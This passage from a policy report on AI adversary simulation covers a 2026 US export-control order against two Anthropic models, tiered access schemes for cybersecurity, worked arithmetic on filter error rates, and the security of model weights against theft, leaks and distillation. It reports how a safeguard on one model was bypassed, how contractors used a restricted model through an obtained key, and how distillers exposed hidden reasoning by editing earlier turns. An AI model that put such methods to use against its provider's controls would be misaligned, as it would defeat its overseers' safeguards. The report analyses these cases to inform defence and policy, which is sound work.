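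BIS repealed it as part of a new rule on chips, which took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will rent a large amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 Nvidia H200 chips.

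People who build simulations will rarely come near that limit. In the earlier example of fine-tuning on a general's statements, one H200 running at 40% of its top speed could do the arithmetic in about three hours, although the model is so large that it would need several chips.

The new rule controls chips and servers, and the repeal leaves model weights without their own control-list entry, though catch-all rules and "is informed" letters still apply to them. The rule is also far from BIS's earlier position on remote use. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to say that providing computing power was a service outside its regulations, and that it backed the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming it needed new authority.

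### The June 2026 order and directive

BIS had already used an "is informed" letter against two specific models in June 2026. The case concerned cyber capability and a disputed flaw in a safeguard, not simulating people, but it is relevant here as the first known use of American export controls against a specific advanced AI model.

The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called for a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order stated that its section on these measures did not authorise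 mandatory licensing of new models.

A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company in a letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

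Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every customer.

The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the firm found no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. It also found no earlier case of Commerce treating a model itself, rather than its weights or source code,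 as controlled technology.

### The disputed flaw

Rozenshtein reports the government's reasons as given by David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar. A trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had shown a way around Fable's safeguards that Sacks said could make a cyber weapon work. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and turned to export control only when it refused. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the government based the decision on its evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

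Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as narrow, essentially a matter of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later tested other models on the same tasks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a vulnerability, and every model tested could do that too.

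If these results are right, the suspension took very little away from attackers. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and wanted the models back on sale. The tests also cover only what Fable did in Amazon's report. Officials may have feared that a variation on the technique would unlock more, and Anthropic concedes that no safeguard is likely to be perfect.

### How access returned and what followed

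On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos for a list of trusted organisations after assessing "diversion risks" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The exemption covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. Mythos remained limited to approved organisations.

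By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company said it blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on the release of future models.

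The suspension had also cut off people who used the models to defend computer systems, and security experts wrote a letter of protest. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Four House members, two from each party, asked in a letter whether other public models had the same ability and whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that the law requires for emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that no other agency had done a review and said that an "is informed" letter did not require one.

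The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of approved partners (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). OpenAI agreed but said this should not become the long-term default.

Anthropic has since published a draft scale for rating safeguard bypasses, which it began developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale rates a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs and how easily others could find it. The June bypass, as Anthropic describes it, would score low on added ability. With a shared scale, the two sides could at least have debated specific criteria.

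### RUSI's criticism

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that advanced models deserve some security attention and that there are reasonable arguments for giving vetted users greater access. It objects that a few officials now decide who may use a model, using criteria that outsiders cannot see. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to models and evaluate them, but published law sets out its powers.

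RUSI expects foreign customers who saw the models disappear overnight to work harder to build their own, or to turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese. It also worries that without a common standard, each company will have to bargain with the government alone. A company already in a dispute with the Pentagon, as Anthropic was, would find it hard to refuse a voluntary request. Kessler gave grounds for this concern when he told Congress that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if developers ignore the voluntary process.

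Publishing the benchmark would show attackers which abilities the NSA fears most and let developers train a model to score just below the threshold. These risks justify keeping the test questions secret, but not withholding the reasons for a ban from the company that has to obey it or leaving that company without a clear way to appeal.

### A similar order on simulation

The June order covers only cyber capability, so officials would need a new benchmark to designate a model as a dangerous simulator. Testers can measure hacking ability by giving a model a computer to break into, but they have no equivalent test for how accurately it simulates a president. Unlike a public benchmark, a secret one could include private decisions that intelligence agencies know about and no model could have memorised from the press. But there would be few such decisions for any one leader, and telling a developer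 which ones its model got right could reveal what the agency knows.

Officials would also struggle to choose which model to restrict. Withdrawing Mythos could in principle have deprived attackers of its unusual hacking abilities. But newer models are not reliably better at imitating people, so attackers who lost the newest one could switch to an older or open-weight model and lose little.

Anthropic got Fable back partly by blocking one specific technique. A simulator has no comparable flaw to fix, because role-play is an ordinary use of a chatbot. The developer could try to block only harmful role-play, but it looks like the harmless kind. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is a rehearsal for blackmail, and a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would block 99 rehearsals and about 10,000 harmless conversations.

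The legal basis would probably be weaker as well. Rozenshtein thinks export law arguably covers outputs that help people carry out cyberattacks, since they may be information needed to use controlled software. A simulated minister's opinions have no such link to a controlled item. They are also closer to ordinary political speech, which would strengthen a First Amendment challenge.

A ban based on nationality would especially hinder research with allies. Under an order like the one of 12 June, the institute that ran the George Mason wargame would probably have needed a licence to let NATO officers play against ChatGPT.

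An order limited to named foreign intelligence services and their contractors would avoid much of this. It would fit the military-intelligence rule better than a worldwide ban did, and providers would only have to screen for listed customers instead of checking everyone's nationality. BIS would still have to show that hosted access is an export, and a listed service could still open an account under a false name or run an open-weight model on its own computers.

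## Giving different users different levels of access

With tiered access, a company that hosts a model can let a police trainer question a simulated extremist and refuse the same request from a stranger. Anthropic and OpenAI already run such schemes for cybersecurity. Neither scheme covers adversary simulation, and some of what makes them workable for cybersecurity is missing there.

### From request to answer

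A filter that reads only the request has to infer the user's purpose from the text, and the user can lie. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes that the provider check something harder to fake, such as whether the user works for a recognised research institution.

In one example, a user asks which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. As the model answers, a classifier sorts the answer into a risk category, here advanced virology. Software then checks whether the user has the verified credentials that category requires. A verified virologist gets the answer, and the provider logs it. An unverified user gets a refusal that explains which verification is missing. If the classification is uncertain, the model keeps answering, but the provider keeps a fuller log and reviews the exchange afterwards. Everyday requests need no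 verification, and the provider refuses clearly harmful requests whoever makes them.

Wybitul would start with just two categories. Access to advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require an organisation's email address and confirmation from its authorised representative. Everything else would be open to all. The provider would publish these requirements so that researchers could get their credentials before they needed them.

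The scheme depends on the classifier. Providers already use separate classifiers to check a model's answers before users see them, and Wybitul thinks these could work for a first version. But a classifier small enough to be fast may be less capable than the model it checks. He therefore suggests building the classifier into the model. During training, examples from a risky subject would update only one small module, and a gate would learn to switch that module on whenever the subject came up. Switching the module on would trigger the credential check.

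The built-in classifier is a proposal that the paper did not test. Wybitul notes that the underlying technique, gradient routing, has shown promise in smaller models but still needs testing in large ones. Even if the classifier worked for virology, it would probably work poorly for simulation. A developer can pick virology papers out of the training data, but a model learns to play characters from novels, interviews and ordinary conversation. A module that held this ability would therefore switch on during much harmless use.

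### Working programmes in cybersecurity

In April 2026 Anthropic launched *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had decided not to release generally because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The first users were eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By June these users had found over 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 more organisations.

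On 6 October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the top tier of a larger scheme with published admission rules, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It now has two tiers under the name Daybreak.

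| Tier | Typical work | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins | Individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on power grids or interbank transfers | Organisations, up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins | Individuals and organisations |
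| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised testing and vulnerability research | Organisations |

An individual who applies to Anthropic shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, it must also attest to background checks and strict control of accounts and devices, and show evidence of skill, such as a testing accreditation. In-house and government teams confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access.

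Individuals applying to OpenAI go through a government ID check and a know-your-customer check like those banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid plan and a physical security key. After approval, access works only once an administrator enables the tier for particular staff or projects and, in OpenAI's coding app, the user switches it on before making a request. OpenAI forbids customers to share their access with outsiders, and buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

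Tiers can differ greatly in which requests a model will answer. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's models responded to advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained for such work and offers only under Daybreak Red, responded to 95.0%. Removing the outer filter made little difference because Sol itself had learned to refuse. Similarly, if a provider's model had learned never to play an extremist recruiter, the provider might have to train a second model for counter-extremism trainers.

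Anthropic relaxes only its cyber safeguards for members of its programme. Red Team Access permits "adversary emulation", but in cybersecurity this means reproducing a hacking group's known techniques, not its members' beliefs. Anthropic also prohibits extortion and election interference in every tier, so even an approved user would not be allowed to rehearse blackmail.

Both companies can ask whether a user owns the system under test or has its owner's permission. This requirement does not work for simulation. A bank can agree to an attack on its own network, but a foreign general will not let users practise threats on a simulation of him. Users would instead need permission from whoever commissioned the work, such as a defence ministry. That would show that the user has a sponsor, but the provider would still have to decide whether to trust the sponsor.

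### Three requests for the same character

Suppose three people ask a chatbot to play a recruiter for a banned armed group who is talking to a lonely nineteen-year-old and answering his doubts. One is a novelist writing a chapter, another trains youth workers to recognise and interrupt recruitment, and the third is a real recruiter who wants a script. All three need the character to be warm, patient and convincing, because a weak portrayal would make both the novel and the training worse.

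Classifying the answers instead of the requests does not help here, because the model could give all three people the same text. A classifier can recognise the specialised knowledge in an answer about advanced virology, but the recruiter's speech may contain only sympathy and poor theological arguments, and the harm depends on who eventually reads it.

A provider could choose categories that are easier to recognise, such as named living officials or members of banned groups. A classifier could probably detect a request to play a particular president quite reliably, but it would also flag satire, school debates and the George Mason wargame. Flagging conversations in which users practise a threat would target the harm more directly, but it would also catch hostage negotiators and scriptwriters. The provider could use such categories to decide when to ask for a credential, but not to identify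 malicious users.

Suitable credentials are also scarcer here than in cybersecurity, which has professional certificates and public records of who discovered which flaw. A trainer might have a contract with a prison service, and a wargame designer might have a university post. A first-time novelist has nothing comparable, so a provider that refuses everyone without a credential would refuse the novelist as well as the recruiter.

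### What a filter does with a million requests

Suppose a provider receives one million requests for simulated people, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. These numbers are illustrative.

malicious requests flagged = 0.95 × 1,000 = 950

harmless requests flagged = 0.02 × 999,000 = 19,980

malicious share of all flagged requests = 950 ÷ 20,930 ≈ 4.5%

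If the provider refuses all 20,930 flagged requests, it turns away 21 legitimate ones for each malicious one. If staff read them instead, at five minutes each, the work takes about 1,740 hours, roughly a year for one person. Requests like the novelist's and the recruiter's would also look the same to the staff.

Identity checks give the provider information that the text of a request lacks. Suppose verified users make 80% of the harmless requests but only 4% of the malicious ones, and the filter works equally well on both groups. If the provider answers and logs flagged requests from verified users but refuses those from everyone else, it refuses 3,996 harmless requests instead of 19,980, and the malicious share of its refusals rises from 4.5% to about 19%.

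But it also answers 38 malicious requests that it would previously have refused, on top of the 50 the filter missed. To offset this, it could use a stricter filter that catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 5% of non-malicious ones.

| Arrangement | Harmless requests refused | Malicious requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original filter, no identity checks | 19,980 | 50 |
| Original filter, flagged requests from verified users answered | 3,996 | 88 |
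| Stricter filter, flagged requests from verified users answered | 9,990 | 50 |

With identity checks and the stricter filter, the provider answers about as many malicious requests as it did at the start but refuses half as many harmless ones. This is the best argument for tiered access. Unverified users are worse off, however, because the provider now refuses 5% of their harmless requests instead of 2%.

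The result depends heavily on how many attackers can get verified. If half of the 1,000 malicious requests came from verified users, the provider with the original filter would answer 525 of them. An extremist acting alone probably can't produce an institutional sponsor. But a state-backed influence firm such as GoLaxy has a real address, staff and business registration, so checking that the organisation exists would not reveal its intentions. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its identification requirements are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

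Providers do adjust their filters. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many cyber defenders were facing high refusal rates by August 2026. Anthropic had made the filters on its Opus 5 model less restrictive than those on Fable 5, and SecurityWeek reports that it expected them to intervene about 85% less often. The looser filters were easier to justify because Anthropic had avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive cyber tasks. That justification would be weaker for simulation, because a less capable model may imitate people about as well as a stronger one.

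### What identity checks cost

Verification requires people to tell a company who they are and what they are working on. Anthropic requires members of its cyber programme to let it retain data by default, with an exemption for some organisations, and *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the default retention period for Mythos models as 30 days. A security team's records may show where its software is weak. Records of adversary simulation could be more revealing. An exile who simulates officials of the government she fled would have to give a foreign company her passport and a list of the officials she was studying. A leak could endanger her relatives at home.

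Anthropic is developing a partial solution called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer would store its own prompts and answers, and automated monitoring would run where they are stored. A defence laboratory might accept this more readily than storage on the provider's servers, though it would still have to let the provider's software inspect its work.

Checks also exclude people for reasons unrelated to their intentions. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. After a technical error in its own process, the company removed access from the affected individual accounts, apologised, and asked people to apply again without promising approval. On OpenAI's user forum, a security researcher describes passing the ID check but still being refused, after Anthropic had verified him immediately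 (*"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*). We can't tell from one complaint how common such failures are, but it illustrates why being able to appeal to a human matters.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a shift of power in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. By controlling access to simulation, they would also help decide which think tanks and countries could use it to study an adversary. A company might reasonably admit NATO governments first, which could leave analysts in a small neutral state without access while their larger neighbours had it.

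Restricting who may use a model can also restrict who hears about the results. Glasswing's early rules limited what members could share, and Congressman Josh Gottheimer objected that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic loosened the rules so that members could share key information outside the programme. Access rules for simulation would need a similar exception. If a vetted institute found that a planned exercise was likely to look like an invasion, it must be able to tell the government planning the exercise.

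### Restricting the simulation as well as the user

A provider can also limit what an approved person does with a simulation. In the 2024 version of their paper on simulating real volunteers, Park and colleagues planned open access to aggregated answers on fixed tasks, such as the share of simulated people who choose each answer to a survey question. Access to individual simulations on open-ended tasks would require a review. The simulations were based on interviews in which volunteers told their life stories and were asked about arrests among their family and friends, so someone who could question an individual simulation freely might get it to repeat such details.

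Releasing only aggregate results protects volunteers well if the provider also sets a minimum group size. It does much less to protect a population from manipulation, because a propagandist looking for the most divisive issue in a city wants the aggregate answer. When the model simulates a single leader, the provider could withhold the transcripts and release only the share of runs in which he escalates. This would protect secret source material that the simulated leader's words might reveal, but a blackmailer could still compare the percentages for two different threats.

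Fixed questions would help more against blackmail. An institute could publish a set of crisis scenarios and let approved users change only a few details, such as whether an ally takes part. Users couldn't test a threat against the president's daughter, because it would not be among the options. Anthropic does something comparable in cybersecurity. Customers can run Mythos 5 inside a product that scans their own code and suggests patches, as *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes. But fixed questions would make simulation much less useful. The CIA's analysts value their chatbot partly because they can ask follow-up questions.

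Approving projects would leave users more freedom. The approval could name the leader, the purpose, the staff and an end date, for example for a six-month study of how a government would interpret naval exercises near its coast. A classifier would then only have to judge whether a question belonged to that study, which is much easier than guessing a stranger's motives. A question about an admiral's gambling debts would stand out. OpenAI and Anthropic already limit access to named projects, workspaces or teams, so the same administrative process could be used here.

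Audit logs would let a reviewer check afterwards whether the staff kept to the approved purpose. They would deter an employee with a private grudge, who could be dismissed, more than a hostile state. A ministry's log would be sensitive, so it would be safer to have it reviewed by an auditor with security clearance inside the ministry than by the AI company.

The owner of a simulation that contains secret or intimate material could require people to use it in a secure room. Statistical agencies already let approved researchers analyse confidential records in such rooms, and staff inspect the results before researchers can take them out. This arrangement would also make it hard to copy thousands of answers for distillation. However, it would be slow, and awkward for a wargame with officers from twelve countries.

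People without direct access to the model could still use its results. Under Anthropic's rules for managed services, a security firm's staff operate the model and review what they deliver, while the client never writes a prompt or sees raw output. A vetted institute could answer a foreign ministry's questions about an adversary in the same way. The ministry would have to reveal its questions to the institute, and the institute's staff would need enough expertise to notice when the simulated adversary's answers were implausible.

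All these limits depend on the provider controlling the simulation, but people may be able to run a useful simulation without a provider. Park and colleagues got their most accurate survey predictions by fine-tuning an open-weight model on volunteers' data, not by prompting Claude Opus 5.5. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a simulator that runs on a laptop and needs no interviews or individual training records. On opinion surveys, its answer distributions matched the real ones about as closely as Opus 5.5's did, although it did worse on new questions. A propagandist with a similar program could avoid the identity check.

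## Why model weights are hard to keep under control

Identity checks stop working once people can run a model without its provider. A restricted ability can spread if outsiders steal the weights, an insider leaks them, or the developer publishes them. Rivals can also distil the model through hosted access or build their own with the same abilities.

### Theft by outsiders

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why weights are worth stealing. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the weights contain the result of that spending. Someone who stole the weights would also need only the model's design, which is harder to keep secret, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

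A stolen general model would add little to an attacker's ability to simulate people, since freely available models do this about as well. An intelligence agency's simulation of a leader would be more valuable to steal, because the thief could question it without limit, learn what the agency thinks would influence the leader, and look for traces of the secret reports used to build it.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the security company Irregular, summarizes a RAND report that the company's chief executive co-wrote. According to the summary, RAND's team interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 distinct kinds of attack on weights. The team then defined five security levels according to the strongest attackers a developer could probably keep out.

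| Security level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort, or not targeting this developer in particular |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | The most capable states' hacking agencies, in their routine operations |
| 5 | The same agencies, when the theft is a top priority |

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first version of a detailed standard for level 5, defines that level as security that "could plausibly thwart" such operations, a weaker claim than "probably".

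RAND notes that most people who work with a model never need to read all its weights. A developer can therefore keep the weights in a few guarded systems and let staff use them through interfaces that prevent copying. But the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that some weights are still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. She expected developers to confine them increasingly to data centres.

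These measures slow research, and a company that sells hosted access can't cut its model off from the internet altogether. An agency with thirty analysts can run its simulation on an isolated network, but that makes it harder to share the simulation with allies.

The public doesn't know which level each developer meets. The FAR.AI speaker could offer only her own estimate. Anthropic reported in May 2025 on a security standard meant to protect weights from theft, but the standard is part of the company's own scale, and a company's report on itself is weaker evidence than an outside inspection. Level 5 still seems to be a goal. Members of the RAND team have proposed a national "sprint" towards it in an essay for IFP, an American think tank, and its detailed standard dates only from 2026.

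### How long the files take to copy

A large general model might have one trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection that carries one gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second, copying them takes:

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

An adapter with 100 million weights at two bytes each takes up 200 megabytes (1.6 gigabits), so a one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy it in 1.6 seconds.

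RAND counts the size of leading models as an advantage for defenders, because it makes copying easier to notice or prevent. The part of a simulation that is specific to an adversary is too small to give defenders that advantage. The table assumes a secure network that lets out no more than one gigabyte a day. It compares the general model, the adapter, the ten thousand statements an agency might use to train the adapter, and a 6,500-word persona prompt, which is as long as the interviews in Park's study.

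| File | Size | Time at one gigabit per second | Time at one gigabyte per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 2.7 years |
| Adapter | 200 megabytes | 1.6 seconds | 4.8 hours |
| Ten thousand statements | about 40 megabytes | 0.3 seconds | about 1 hour |
| Persona prompt | about 40 kilobytes | under a thousandth of a second | about 4 seconds |

The limit would protect the general model very well but would hardly protect the rest. A thief who steals an adapter also needs the model it was made for, but can download that model if its weights are open. This is a reason for an agency to build its simulations on a closed model installed on its own network, though the agency would then depend on the model's supplier.

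The statements are an even better target than the adapter because they work with any model, including better ones released later, and a thief could use them to train a new adapter in hours. An agency that guarded the adapter to level 5 but left the statements on an ordinary office server would have gained almost nothing. Secrecy rules already require American agencies to protect intercepted calls wherever they store them, but do not require this of a private institute that has built a simulation from interviews with exiles. The institute has to decide for itself to guard the recordings as carefully as the model.

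Someone who steals a cognitive digital twin gets only a snapshot, because the owner's later updates don't reach the stolen copy. This limits the harm if the twin represents a town's shifting mood, but information about a leader's formative experiences and private fears stays useful for years.

### Leaks by insiders

When RAND published its report, it knew of at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. In early 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked, and its chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

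The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a more recent case, in which a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's hosted models. They used models outside their assigned work, including the restricted Mythos Preview, but nobody took any weights. The route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

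Anthropic could cut off the contractors' key because the model was on servers it controlled. If the contractors had copied the weights, losing the key would not have stopped them from using the model.

Developers can reduce the danger by giving fewer people access, logging what they do and requiring two people to approve any copying. These measures slow work down, and researchers may resent the suspicion. With an adversary simulation, analysts who know the region well may also never get to question the simulated leader and point out his mistakes.

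These precautions protect files better than they protect knowledge. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the earlier work to the techniques behind AI models, and identifies 44 ways those techniques can get out. Some require only a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. RAND considers the techniques far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads.

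What analysts learn from a simulation is also hard to control. An analyst who has watched a simulated president back down whenever an ally stays out can pass that on in one sentence. An agency can limit who sees which results, but those people can still tell others.

### Open release

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives everyone the same files a thief would get, and usually includes instructions for using them. Most developers that do this have good reasons. Researchers can examine an open model, small companies can build on it, and a defence laboratory can keep its questions private by running it on its own computers.

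In return, the developer gives up control over use. In the working draft *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) concludes that it is not practical to stop sophisticated users from misusing models. Safeguards on hosted models work modestly well, but open models have no effective constraints, and anyone can fine-tune them cheaply. He recommends focusing on the consequences of misuse. For simulation, that could mean helping officials report blackmail early, or removing the fake accounts that propagandists use to post messages they have rehearsed.

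Developers cannot recall model weights once they have published them. In June 2026 Anthropic could suspend Fable for every customer within hours of a government order because customers had never had copies of the model. A developer that regrets an open release can delete the file from its website and withdraw the licence. Law-abiding companies might then stop using the model, but the copies on private drives and foreign servers would still work. Releasing a repaired version doesn't help either, since someone who wants the dangerous ability will keep the old one. RAND therefore sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public, and says developers should weigh the risks before they release it.

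### Removing data and resisting tampering

Some researchers have tried to make open models safe in ways that last after release. One method is to remove dangerous material from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this for text related to biological weapons, using models with 6.9 billion weights. The models did little or no worse on unrelated subjects, and they largely resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of text. But they could still use the information when somebody put it in the prompt.

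That exception matters little for a would-be bioweapon maker who doesn't have the information, but it makes the method ineffective against simulation. People who simulate an adversary normally supply the information themselves, in a persona prompt or an archive. An obscure colonel doesn't appear in the general model's training data, so there is nothing to remove. To prevent simulation of a famous president, the developer would have to remove speeches, biographies and news reports, which would leave the model without information about recent history. The developer would also have to remove most fiction, because models learn to play characters from it.

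Another approach is tamper resistance, in which the developer trains the model so that later fine-tuning fails to remove its safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2024. Later that year, Qi and colleagues tested it and a similar method in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning could overcome protections that had looked durable. Methods may have improved since, but a developer can't strengthen the safeguards on weights it has already released, so they need to hold against every later attempt to remove them.

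Even a reliable method would need a behaviour to block. For biology, the developer can train the model to refuse questions about making pathogens more dangerous. The equivalent for simulation would be refusing to play hostile people, which would make the model useless to defence laboratories. A narrower safeguard might block requests for help writing a threat, but a blackmailer could write the threat himself and ask only how a simulated minister would react.

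### Distillation through hosted access

*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. It found that distillation can preserve selected skills of a leading model in a smaller system that costs less to run, but can't reproduce everything the leading model can do. The benefits vary considerably between skills, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Anthropic's main safety objection to distillation is that the copy can acquire the original model's abilities without its safeguards.

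Copying one skill may not take much data. In a 2024 project that Reuters describes, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and got 10,750 examples for training Alibaba's Qwen.

Campaigns to copy a model's general abilities are far larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 exchanges per account. At that rate, about 16 accounts could put 10,750 questions to a simulated president. A provider that looks for industrial volumes could easily miss so few accounts, so a valuable simulation would need its own limit on questions per user.

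The provider can also hide some of the model's output. Before answering, Claude writes out its reasoning, which is valuable training material for a rival because it shows how the model solves a problem. Anthropic encrypts this reasoning before returning it to software customers, but distillers found they could expose it by altering earlier parts of a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a request to its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, now fails if the customer has changed anything before the encrypted reasoning, unless the customer agrees to have that reasoning dropped. On several slightly older models, the rule covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026.

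Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's new methods have reduced the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts and says its safeguards wrongly block less than 0.1% of requests.

Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that these are Anthropic's own early figures, and that the company admits it doesn't know how long the defences will hold. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers also get round the defences by buying records of conversations that other people have had through legitimate accounts, which is hard to prevent.

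Hiding a model's reasoning would protect a simulation less than it protects a programming assistant. Someone trying to copy a simulated president mostly wants the president's replies, which the provider has to show to every user. The reasoning would still be worth hiding, since it might reveal which beliefs the simulation attributes to the president.

The defences cost money and inconvenience users. Clubic reports that Anthropic gave up several trillion tokens of paid traffic, and that since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests, including some from legitimate users. Some developers have had to rewrite their software. Software for simulating crises is likely to be affected, because analysts may want to change earlier moves. For example, to test whether an ally's support matters, an analyst may return to the fifth round of a crisis, change the ally's move and continue from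 there. That alters the earlier conversation, so either the request fails or the simulated president continues without the reasoning behind his previous moves.

### The dispute with China

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to the agencies, distillation is the core of these companies' strategy.

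EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026, and more than 23 million to Moonshot. These counts don't show how much the exchanges improved the resulting models.

The advisory gives few details that outsiders could check, and one of them looks wrong. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, and it dates R1's release to early 2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for a later update, but the agencies don't say so.

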